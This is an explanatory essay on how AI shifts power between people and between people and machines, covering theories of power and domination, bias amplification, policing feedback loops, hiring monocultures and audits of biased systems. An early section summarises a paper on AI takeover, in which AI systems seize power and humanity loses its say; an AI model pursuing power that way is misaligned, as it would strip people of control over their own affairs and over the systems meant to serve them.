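# AI and power: between people, and between people and machines

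## What does it mean for AI to shift power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that draw inferences from data, generate text and images, or work towards goals that people set for them. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes how governments and companies already use these systems to help decide who gets healthcare, housing, a visa, a loan or bail, and what people see when they search the web. This use has led to two quite different claims about power.

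One claim is that AI deepens inequality between people. AI systems learn from records of what people have done and written, pick up the prejudices in those records, and carry them into decisions about very large numbers of people. In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) argues that automated classification that reflects a history of disadvantage reinforces that disadvantage, because computers apply the same categories more uniformly than people do, and organisations can store, share and reuse the results. If this is right, the winners are the groups of people that the old pattern already favoured, and perhaps also those who own or run the systems.

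The other claim is that people in general may lose power to AI systems. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines the case where AI systems actively seize power, and separates it from the case where a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else. The second case may be just as frightening, but it concerns power between people. Bales has in mind future systems, more capable and far more widespread than those that existed when he wrote. He assumes these systems gain power so that he can ask what would follow, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

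So the claims differ in who gains, and they could both be true. Both can be applied to an invented example, in which an employer advertises some jobs and 1,000 people apply. The recruiter cannot read them all carefully, so the employer gives the applications to a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce and assess writing. The model ranks the applications from best to worst. The recruiter reads the top 50, invites ten people to interview, and never opens the other 950. Here the employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system on other people. The *developer* is the company that built the model.

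### Power over and power to

Most discussions of power start from a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who turns traffic left when most of it would have gone straight has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would do that anyway.

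Dahl gave the idea a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B acts in a certain way if A does something, and p₂ the probability if A does not. The amount of A's power over B in that matter is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M is negative when a request makes the act less likely, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming. Because the measure doesn't depend on what A intends, an employer could have power over applicants through unintended effects of a ranking. Dahl limited the relation to human beings and their groups and offices, but mainly to keep the subject manageable, which leaves open whether a machine could take A's place.

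The formula is a little narrow for hiring, because an employer that turns an applicant down leaves her without a salary but does not get her to do anything. Lazar counts such direct effects as power too, so breaking someone's arm is an exercise of power over him, whatever he does next. In this wider sense, "power over" is one party's ability to change what another does, has or can choose.

"Power to" is the ability to bring about what one wants, whether or not that affects anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this usage to Thomas Hobbes, who called power a person's present means to some future good. Some theorists treat "power over", the ability to impose one's will on others, as one kind of "power to", while others think the word "power" has two meanings. An applicant who writes a better covering letter with a chatbot gains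 power to do something but no power over anyone. If all 1,000 applicants for a job improve their letters equally, they can all write better letters than before, but their ranking stays the same.

AI distributes "power to", the ability to do things, unevenly. Lazar argues that it mostly goes to people with access to the technology, who are generally already well off, though language models might also bring expert help to people who cannot pay for an expert. "Power" has a similar sense in much of the writing on AI takeover. When Bales speaks of AI systems acquiring power, he means roughly money, technology and whatever else helps an agent pursue many different goals. AI systems could have more of these without people having less, so anyone who claims that AI shifts power from people to machines needs a further argument that people lose when machines gain. Bales's paper examines that step and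 distinguishes several forms the loss could take, from illegitimate control over individuals to humanity losing its say in the course of civilisation.

### Agents and structures

In all these cases somebody, or at least something, exercises the power, which philosophers call agential power. Structural power is the way roles, rules and norms systematically shape people's prospects without any single agent deciding the outcome. Suppose employers generally prefer unbroken careers, and people who have looked after children or ageing parents tend to have gaps in theirs. Carers then do worse across the job market, although no employer created the pattern and none could end it alone.

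Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as power. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that power is widely dispersed in modern industrial societies, so an account that looks only for a few powerful people misses how domination works there. Lazar prefers to keep the word for agents, because other concepts can describe what structures do to people's prospects. He grants that structures often determine who has power over whom.

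The dispute is partly about words, but AI gives it practical consequences. Naudts points out that a model trained on internet forums takes in the latent beliefs and stereotypes of the people who write there. Once an employer uses such a model to rank applicants, a pattern that belonged to nobody in particular becomes part of one organisation's procedure, and applicants can complain to that organisation.

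### Domination

Power over people can be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. The most influential modern account of it comes from Philip Pettit, who belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy. On this account, being free means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

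Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, imagines a person in front of several open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. The doorkeeper leaves them all open, but the person goes where she likes only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control. Besides shutting a door, a controller can interfere with a choice by attaching a penalty to an option, which turns it into a different and worse one, or by misleading the person about what the option is.

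Pettit earlier wrote that a dominator has the capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in certain choices of another (quoted in Gädeke 2019, *Does a Mugger Dominate?*). Philosophers have argued ever since about what "arbitrary" means. *What Is Arbitrary Power?* (Arnold and Harris 2017) sets out three readings, and the hiring case shows how they differ. For Frank Lovett, power is arbitrary when nothing constrains it, so an employer bound by published and reliably enforced ranking rules might not have arbitrary power. On Pettit's later view, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, so rules that the employer wrote alone would not be enough. On his early view, power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track those people's interests.

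A common objection is that this view counts too many relationships as domination, since strong people could always hit weaker ones and a nurse could always harm a patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) surveys the replies. One counts only what a person could do without risking punishment. Another, from Lovett's earlier work, considers how hard it is to leave the relationship. Someone who can easily find an equally good job depends little on any one boss.

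Hiring is an awkward case for Pettit. He holds that an offer a person may refuse adds to her options, so an employer who makes no offer has not obviously interfered with anything. A boss who may sack an employee at will is a clearer example of domination. Nineteenth-century labour republicans, however, argued that people who can earn a living only by working for some boss are already unfree, before any particular boss has power over them. Their complaint is about a structure, and whether structures can dominate people remains open. Pettit and Lovett say that only agents can. Gädeke disagrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same question with the case of warehouse workers whose hours and dismissals depend on software they cannot contest.

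### How power works on people, and how to measure it

Lazar sorts power by what it changes. Power can act on people's *interests*, as when an AI tool helps a court decide who stays in jail before trial. It can act on their *options*. Some car leases are "smart contracts" that disable the vehicle after a missed payment, and Meta put a four-foot boundary around the figures in its virtual world to stop users from groping one another. It can also act on their *beliefs and desires*, through search results, recommendations and advertising. The 1,000 applicants might meet all three. The ranking affects their interests, an online form that rejects applications without a degree certificate removes an option, and a job site that never recommends the vacancy to some people keeps them from learning that it exists. The order of the list also affects the recruiter, because it shapes what she thinks of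 candidates before she reads their applications.

For Lazar, the amount of power at stake depends on its degree, scope and concentration. *Degree* is how substantial and robust the effects on a person are. The car lease raises it, because a penalty that is always enforced affects a debtor more than one they might escape. *Scope* is how much of a person's life the power affects. *Concentration* concerns how many people one party has power over. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the company that sells it can influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions, which individuals could once do only through legislatures and courts. Even a tiny degree of power over each person may add up. Someone who can sway each voter by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one of them but a good deal over an evenly divided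 electorate.

These measures come close to the ones Dahl used for comparing responses: change in probability, scope and number of people. He warned that there is no satisfying way to combine them. For example, he could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it arbitrary to say who had more power. Similarly, saying that AI has made somebody "more powerful" means little unless we know by which measure and over whom.

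### Why a biased ranking is not yet a shift of power

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats or judges members of different groups. Whether the difference is unjust is a separate question that may depend on what the job requires. Bias amplification occurs when a system's outputs, or decisions made with it, show a larger difference between groups than the data or people it learned from.

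Suppose, using made-up figures, that 500 of the applicants are under 45 and 500 are older, and that the model learned from the employer's past shortlists, which included 6% of younger applicants and 4% of older ones. If the model's top 50 contains 30 younger and 20 older people, it has reproduced the old gap of two percentage points. If it contains 35 younger and 15 older people, the rates are 7% and 3%, so the model has amplified the bias by doubling the gap. When Naudts writes that automation amplifies classifications, however, he means that it increases their reach and impact. In his sense, a two-point gap that spreads from one employer to a thousand has been amplified, even though it hasn't widened.

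Suppose the employer only ran the model as a trial, and the recruiter still went through the applications by hand. The list would be just as biased, but it would change nobody's prospects. Or suppose the recruiter relies on the list, and it reproduces the old 30 and 20. Older applicants are treated no better, but their chance of a place is 4% with or without the model, and the employer could already turn them away. The model has continued an existing inequality of power without changing it. With 35 and 15, five places do change hands. That is a difference in who gets what, and it may grow into a difference in power because, as Naudts insists, a job opens a whole range of other opportunities. But the ranking alone does not establish that this happens.

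AI can also shift power without being biased. When an unbiased model does the first sorting of 1,000 applicants instead of a recruiter, the recruiter loses influence over that sorting, and whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions gains some.

### Who might gain or lose

A single applicant could lose a job and the income that comes with it, and she sees only her own rejection. A group, such as the older applicants, can lose places to another group without any member being able to tell from their own letter. The recruiter saves days of reading but loses much of her discretion, though she still picks ten people out of 50 and the decision is formally hers.

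The employer gains power to process far more applications than its staff could read. It may also gain power over applicants if the model applies the employer's preferences more consistently than a tired recruiter would. At the same time, it may come to depend on a product that it did not make and might not understand. The developer has probably never heard of these applicants, but if many employers rent the same model, one change to it could reorder all their shortlists, giving the developer a small but highly concentrated degree of power.

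The last possible holder of power is the system itself. In *Computational Authority in Platform Society*, Airoldi (2023) finds sociologists divided over whether machine-learning systems act with some independence or only as parts of a network of people and equipment. Lazar thinks a system may hold power once it is beyond the effective control of those who design and deploy it, meaning they cannot in practice direct, correct or stop it. If the model only carries out what the employer and developer want, every gain in this example goes to people.

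## How can a biased system widen the gaps between groups of people?

If a model ranks older applicants exactly as low as past recruiters did, the gap between age groups doesn't change. The gap grows only if something else happens, either while the model is being trained or after people start using it. Researchers have described several ways this can happen, but none is inevitable, and some are weaker than they first appear.

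### Predicting the wrong thing

An organisation often wants to know something that nobody records. For example, a hospital wants to know which patients need extra care, but it has only their bills. So the developer trains a model to predict the bills, and the hospital treats the predictions as if they measured need.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups of patients are equally ill and that every patient needs $10,000 worth of care a year. People in group A get all of it. People in group B live further from a clinic and have worse insurance, so they get $7,000 worth. A model that predicts costs perfectly will predict $10,000 for each person in A and $7,000 for each person in B. If the hospital offers a support programme to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will admit everyone in group A and no one in group B. Someone in group B would have to need more than about $11,400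 worth of care to qualify. A widely used American health-care algorithm also used cost as a measure of need.

The gap widens because the extra help goes to people who were already getting more care. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, and checking the predictions against later bills wouldn't reveal it, because the system would be predicting costs correctly. This happens only when costs understate need by different amounts in the two groups. If everybody got 70% of the care they needed, ranking patients by cost would still put them in the correct order.

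Crime data have a similar weakness. Police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used a program called PredPol to plan patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that PredPol predicts where police will log incidents, which isn't the same as where crime will happen.

In hiring, nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how one vendor, pymetrics, dealt with this. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, the vendor then trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database. In effect, the vendor used similarity to current employees as a proxy for being good at the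 job. If an employer had mostly hired one sort of person, and such people played a little differently from others, the model would favour more of them. The researchers could not tell how often this happened, because they had no separate measure of who would have been good at the work.

### Exaggerating a pattern during training

A model can also exaggerate a pattern in accurate records. For example, a program might have to decide whether the person in a photograph is painting. In the photographs it learned from, 75% of the women and 25% of the men were painting. Some new photographs are too blurred to tell. If the program always answers "painting" for the women in these photographs, it will be right 75% of the time. If it answers "painting" for a random three-quarters of them, it will be right only 62.5% of the time. Training the program for accuracy can therefore lead it to label 100% of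 the women in blurred photographs as painting, when only 75% are.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) uses a similar painting example to compare ways of measuring the effect. The counts on the left of the table come from that paper. The counts on the right are a hypothetical model's answers for the same 80 people, assuming the model always identifies women and men correctly.

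| | Painting | Not painting | Model answers "painting" | Model answers "not painting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 10 | 34 | 6 |
| Men | 10 | 30 | 6 | 34 |

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) introduced the first published measure of amplification. It takes the group that makes up more than half of the people doing an activity and calculates how much that group's share grows in the model's answers. Here women are 30 of the 40 painters (0.75) and 34 of the 40 people the model labels as painters (0.85), so the amplification is 0.10.

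Wang and Russakovsky look at the rates within each group instead. For each group they calculate

Δ = (share of the group that the model labels as painting) − (share of the group that is painting)

They reverse the sign of Δ for any group that paints less than expected for its size, then take the average. For women, Δ is 34/40 − 30/40 = 0.10. For men, it is 6/40 − 10/40 = −0.10, which becomes 0.10 when reversed. The average is again 0.10.

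The two measures agree here because the groups are the same size and half of the people are painting. In the hiring example, where the younger applicants' places went from 30 to 35 out of 50, Zhao's measure gives 0.10, but Wang and Russakovsky's gives 0.01 because each group's success rate moved by only one percentage point. Both scores come from the same shift of five places, so an amplification score means little unless we know which formula produced it.

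Zhao's measure can even show a decrease in bias when bias has increased. Wang and Russakovsky give a case where 30 of 90 people in a large group do something, and 20 of 30 people in a small group do. People in the small group are twice as likely to do it, but most of the people who do it are in the large group. A model that answers "no" for everyone in the large group and "yes" for everyone in the small one has plainly exaggerated the difference. Zhao's measure gives −0.6, a decrease in bias, while Wang and Russakovsky's gives +0.33.

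Their measure also separates two kinds of error that need different fixes. In one collection of photographs, men made up 70% of the people shown with keyboards, but 83% in a model's answers. The model under-reported keyboards in pictures of men and over-reported men in pictures of keyboards, so the error came from how it identified gender, not from adding keyboards to pictures of men. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off for labelling somebody a man, so that the model used the label about as often as men appeared, the total amplification on Zhao's measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. At least some amplification is therefore easy to remove, and a model that made no mistakes would produce none.

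A score of zero amplification is only weak evidence that a model is unbiased, though. Suppose 20 of 40 women and 20 of 40 men are painting, and a model labels 30 of the women and 10 of the men as painters. The two errors cancel out in Wang and Russakovsky's formula, so the score is zero. Simulations in *DPA* (2024) confirm that the score stays at zero on balanced data however biased the model becomes.

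Somebody also has to decide what the right answers are. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that matched pronouns with occupations. Its amplification was about 0.14 when measured against an equal split of "he" and "she", and about −0.13 when measured against American employment statistics. They also found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off in COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. Yet it wrongly labelled people as high risk at very different rates in the two racial groups they compared. Such programs typically learn from arrest records, so a program could match its data perfectly and still reproduce any bias in the arrests.

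### Feedback loops

When people act on a model's output, they change the data it learns from next. Predictive policing is the standard example of this feedback loop. Police record crimes where they patrol, and the software sends them back to the places where they recorded crimes. Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn of coloured balls, a common device in probability theory.

Suppose a police force has one officer and two districts. An urn starts with 60 red balls for the crimes on record in district A and 40 black balls for those in district B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour, so she learns nothing that day about the other district. If she comes across a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. Otherwise she leaves the urn as it was.

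Suppose the two districts really have equal crime, so that a visit to either one is equally likely to turn up an incident. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of the new balls are red. After the next ball goes in, the expected share of red balls is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same holds at every later step, so the old 60:40 split persists forever on average, even though the districts are identical. The share of red balls in a single urn will shift a little before it settles, usually between 50% and 70%. If the officer instead chose her district by tossing a coin, the new records would eventually show that crime was equal.

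Now suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. Ensign and colleagues aim for each district's share of police to match its share of crime, which would give A about 48% of the patrols. They prove that in the long run A gets none, even though it started with more crime on record. More visits to B lead to more records there, which lead to more visits, and nothing in the system corrects this. The loop can therefore replace the original bias with a much larger one in the other direction.

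With crime rates this close, the long run can be very long. On the urn's average path, B needs about 65,000 patrols to draw level with A, and chance could make the wait far shorter or longer. Patrols shift faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data from Oakland, California. Two districts began with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. In proportion to its crime rate, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share rose towards 100%.

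Police also hear about crimes from residents, who may call whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose that residents' reports and patrols' discoveries count equally, and that people in both districts report crime at the true rate. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives district A 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6%. In their simulations, however, PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with a large number of reports. Real reporting also varies by area and by type of crime.

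The proposed correction is simple. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball, and adds a ball of the first colour only if the second is the other colour. With 60 red and 40 black balls and equal crime rates, the chance of adding a red ball is 0.6 × 0.4 times the crime rate, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.4 × 0.6 times the same rate. These are equal, so the urn moves towards an even split. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, matching the rates. The correction discards a larger share of the crimes found in districts that police visit more often. A police force can do this by filtering the data that go into a program, without changing the program itself. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn appeared to settle at the true split, and PredPol's predictions moved around it with a lot of noise.

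All of this assumes that patrols find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers stop people more readily in one district, the extra records will look like extra crime, and correcting for the number of visits won't remove them.

Ensign and colleagues expect similar loops in hiring, lending, college admissions and predictions of reoffending. An employer who opens only 50 of 1,000 applications never finds out whether any of the other 950 applicants would have done well. The employer could weaken the loop by interviewing a few of those applicants at random, though some of the interviews would be wasted.

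### One model for many employers

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar models *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and one person applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same model with the same criteria, they all make the same decision about her, so the chance is 50%.

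Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this result outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measure it by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. A score of 1 means there is no more shared failure than chance would produce, and the ten employers with one model score 512.

Real labour markets are much less extreme than that. The pymetrics data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, but very few people applied to different companies through the same model. Even so, the models rejected 10% of the people who applied for four positions all four times, and 4% of those who applied for ten positions all ten times. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of about 42% would mean that roughly 3% of people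 were rejected four times out of four, and fewer than one in 5,000 ten times out of ten. Bommasani and colleagues make a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and also find more repeated rejection than chance predicts.

As evidence that the shared vendor may explain this, Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and repeated rejection was about as common as chance predicts. But the economists had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and some might do badly everywhere even if every employer judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects the finding. They also ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of the models, and each person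 passed at least 52. Still, applicants who applied more broadly would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

When every system rejects the same people, the gap between groups widens only if those people come disproportionately from one group. In the 2022 experiments, models trained on the same American census records often failed the same individuals, but there was little sign that they failed the same racial groups. In one test with photographs, models adapted from a common, broadly trained model failed the same people less often than models built separately from a narrow set of pictures, although sharing a model was expected to have the opposite effect.

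The pymetrics data contain racial gaps, although the vendor tried to remove bias from each model. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a hiring procedure may deserve investigation if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants passed, a ratio of 0.9. But about 11% of individual positions fell short of the standard for Black applicants, and those positions received roughly a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An audit of the vendor's combined figures would have missed this. A common vendor can pass the same flaw to employers who have never dealt with one another, although the gap doesn't show that separate vendors would have treated Black applicants better.

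Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the ten-employer sum is misleading. If 100 people want 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the employers share a model. When the first employer hires its favourite, the second moves on to the runner-up, so being rejected once doesn't mean being rejected by everyone. The sum makes separate models look better because it counts everyone who passes a fixed bar, without limiting the number of vacancies, and so treats separate models as if they came with more jobs.

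They also question whether sharing a model makes a whole group more likely to lose out, since it could raise or lower that risk. If every available model puts some group at the bottom, a single shared model is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture of models might not. If no model is that extreme, a shared model can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still can, because someone whom every employer ranks second may never get an offer.

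This is a good reply to the claim that shared models create more unemployment, but it is less convincing about who stays unemployed. If the same stable model sorts applicants in every round of hiring, the same ten people may miss out each time, whereas separate judgements would spread the rejections across more people. Long unemployment can itself make an interview less likely, so the gap between those at the bottom and everyone else can grow even if the number of jobs stays fixed. Employers might also avoid pursuing the same candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) treats the case where every firm interviews the top scorers as a naive baseline, and studies firms that choose more strategically.

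A scoring model shared by many employers or colleges may even narrow the gap between applicants who can afford to apply widely and those who can't. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) analyzes this effect mathematically. When employers or colleges score applicants independently, each application is another chance of a lucky high score. With a shared model, extra applications bring the same score again, so they help less. Peng and Garg note that in one American college admissions cycle, applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Their analysis keeps the number of places fixed, so sharing a model changes who misses out but not how many do. It doesn't cover the case where the shared score is biased against a group.

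Employers can also be worse off when they share a ranking system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own rough ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms would choose the shared ranking, although both would hire better people on average if neither did. This is because the firm that hires second takes the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first firm, instead of using an independent ranking. The result concerns the quality of the people hired and implies nothing by itself about gaps between groups.

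### Models that learn from other models

Language models learn from text, and a growing amount of text comes from language models. This creates another feedback loop, which can run without anyone acting on a decision.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 70% of the engineers in human writing are men, 20 points above an even split, and that each new model exaggerates the lean in its training text by a tenth. If every model learns only from the text of the one before, the share of men goes from 70% to 72%, then 74.2%, then 76.6%, and by the tenth model every engineer is a man. If half of each model's training text still comes from people, the share levels off at about 74%. If a quarter does, it levels off at about 81%. So the bias can stop growing when enough human writing keeps entering the data, or when the models don't exaggerate. The growth lasts longer if people start to write like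 the models, because then the human text shifts too.

Groups that are rarely mentioned can also disappear from a model's training data by chance, without any bias. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain small community, and the next model is trained only on 1,000 sentences chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the community. That model would then have no examples to learn from, and its output wouldn't restore them for the model after it. For a group mentioned in one sentence in 100, the chance of disappearing this way is about 1 in 23,000. Researchers call this sort of loss model collapse. It affects small groups most, and keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevents it.

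Skewed text affects people's prospects less directly than the other mechanisms do. A model's skewed account of who becomes an engineer affects applicants only if somebody uses the model to rank them, advise them or write about them.

### When a fairness rule makes things worse

Requiring a model's decisions to treat groups equally, for example by making a bank approve the same share of loans in each group, can widen the gap over time, even though the rule is meant to close it.

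Suppose that repaying a loan raises someone's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Those borrowers gain at least 20 points on average. Now suppose a rule requires equal approval rates for two groups, and one group has a smaller share of people above the 80% line. To comply, the bank lends to some people in that group with a 70% chance of repaying. Their scores rise by 5 points on average, so the rule helps them. If the bank must also lend to people with a 60% chance, their scores fall by 10 points on average, a loss they would have avoided without the rule because the bank would have turned them down.

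*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu and colleagues, examines this problem over one round of decisions. It finds that common fairness rules don't in general improve a disadvantaged group's position, and can harm it in cases where a lender with no such rule would have done no harm. In the example, the result depends on how far the bank has to lower its cut-off. Lowering it can help, because people with a 70% chance of repaying would have gained from a loan that the bank would never have offered them without a fairness rule.

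## What has been found where biased systems were used or tested?

Most studies of biased AI measure only what a system recommends. A few examine the real decisions organisations then make, and hardly any track what happens to the people concerned over the following years. As a result, researchers know much more about whether systems are biased than about whether they change anyone's position.

### A hospital and a tax office

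The best-known case is an American health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for a programme of extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill White patients.

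Obermeyer and colleagues then calculated who would have qualified if equally ill patients had been given an equal chance. The Black share of the patients put forward for the programme would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a large difference in eligibility, but they did not measure how missing the programme affected anyone's health or earnings.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, the excess illness among Black patients fell by 84%. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the product, to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it.

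In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the losses are much clearer than how much the algorithm contributed to them. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest risk scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. But officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and their customers, so many parents came under suspicion without being selected by risk score.

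A parent who made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, could lose the entire benefit and have to repay several years of it. Debts often reached tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused payment plans to parents they classed as fraudulent or grossly negligent. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) counts the affair among the cases where governments used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them a chance to appeal. Dutch parents could in fact object and go to court, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so an appeal was of little use to a parent who had made a real but trivial mistake.

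The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and tens of thousands of parents later qualified for compensation. In this case people's position clearly changed for years, but nobody has separated the effect of the model from the effects of the repayment rule and the officials who enforced it. A model without the nationality input would have sent a different set of parents into the same procedure.

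### Language models as recruiters

Audits of hiring models use a method from labour economics. Researchers make copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, choose names that Americans associate with a particular race or sex, and compare the results.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) simulated a search for the résumés that best match a job, using embedding models, which turn a document into a long list of numbers. GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reported that the three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. These percentages are the share of statistical tests in which a group came out significantly ahead, not the share of applicants selected, so a small but consistent difference could produce them. Black men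 did worst, and were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of the tests. The length of a résumé and how common a name was also affected the selection.

Audits of chat models have often found the opposite. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates across several versions of the experiment. They suspect the cause is post-training, the later stage when developers adjust a model's behaviour and try, among other things, to remove bias. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* adds that the adverse impact ratio, the measure behind the four-fifths rule, was too imprecise to support strong conclusions on the same question.

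Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made the largest comparison of models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took about 6,000 real job adverts and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Fourteen models then decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points.

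None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names significantly, even after a correction for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for six models, in percentage points.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | 5.80 for women |
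| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | no clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is their only model for 2023, so the reversal could partly reflect something peculiar to that model.

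Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no sign of bias in five current models. They put each of 12 job applications under 40 different names, did the same for credit files and emergency patients, and sent the models 40,726 requests. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 of a point, which could be a real but very small effect. For hiring, the study was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty of the size an earlier benchmark had reported, but it was not precise enough to do so for lending or medical triage.

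### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of model. Embedding models that match documents have usually been trained differently from chat models that make decisions. If post-training pushes chat models towards women and minority candidates, there is no reason to expect the same effect in a model built only for search.

The direction of bias can also depend on the task. Vohra and Ravikiran cite an earlier study in which models favoured some groups when comparing job candidates, but proposed lower salaries for the same groups when considering people one at a time. They designed their own audit to test a similar reversal from a benchmark on charitable aid, where models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals singly but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. The audit found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage.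 However, it let models declare a tie, whereas the earlier audits forced a strict order, which may have caused part of the original effect.

Studies also differ in what they compare a named candidate with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a copy that had no name. On a weak résumé, one model gave Black, Hispanic and White candidates alike lower scores than the nameless copy. Other models scored named candidates higher than the nameless one. A model could therefore penalise every name in the experiment and still show no gap between races.

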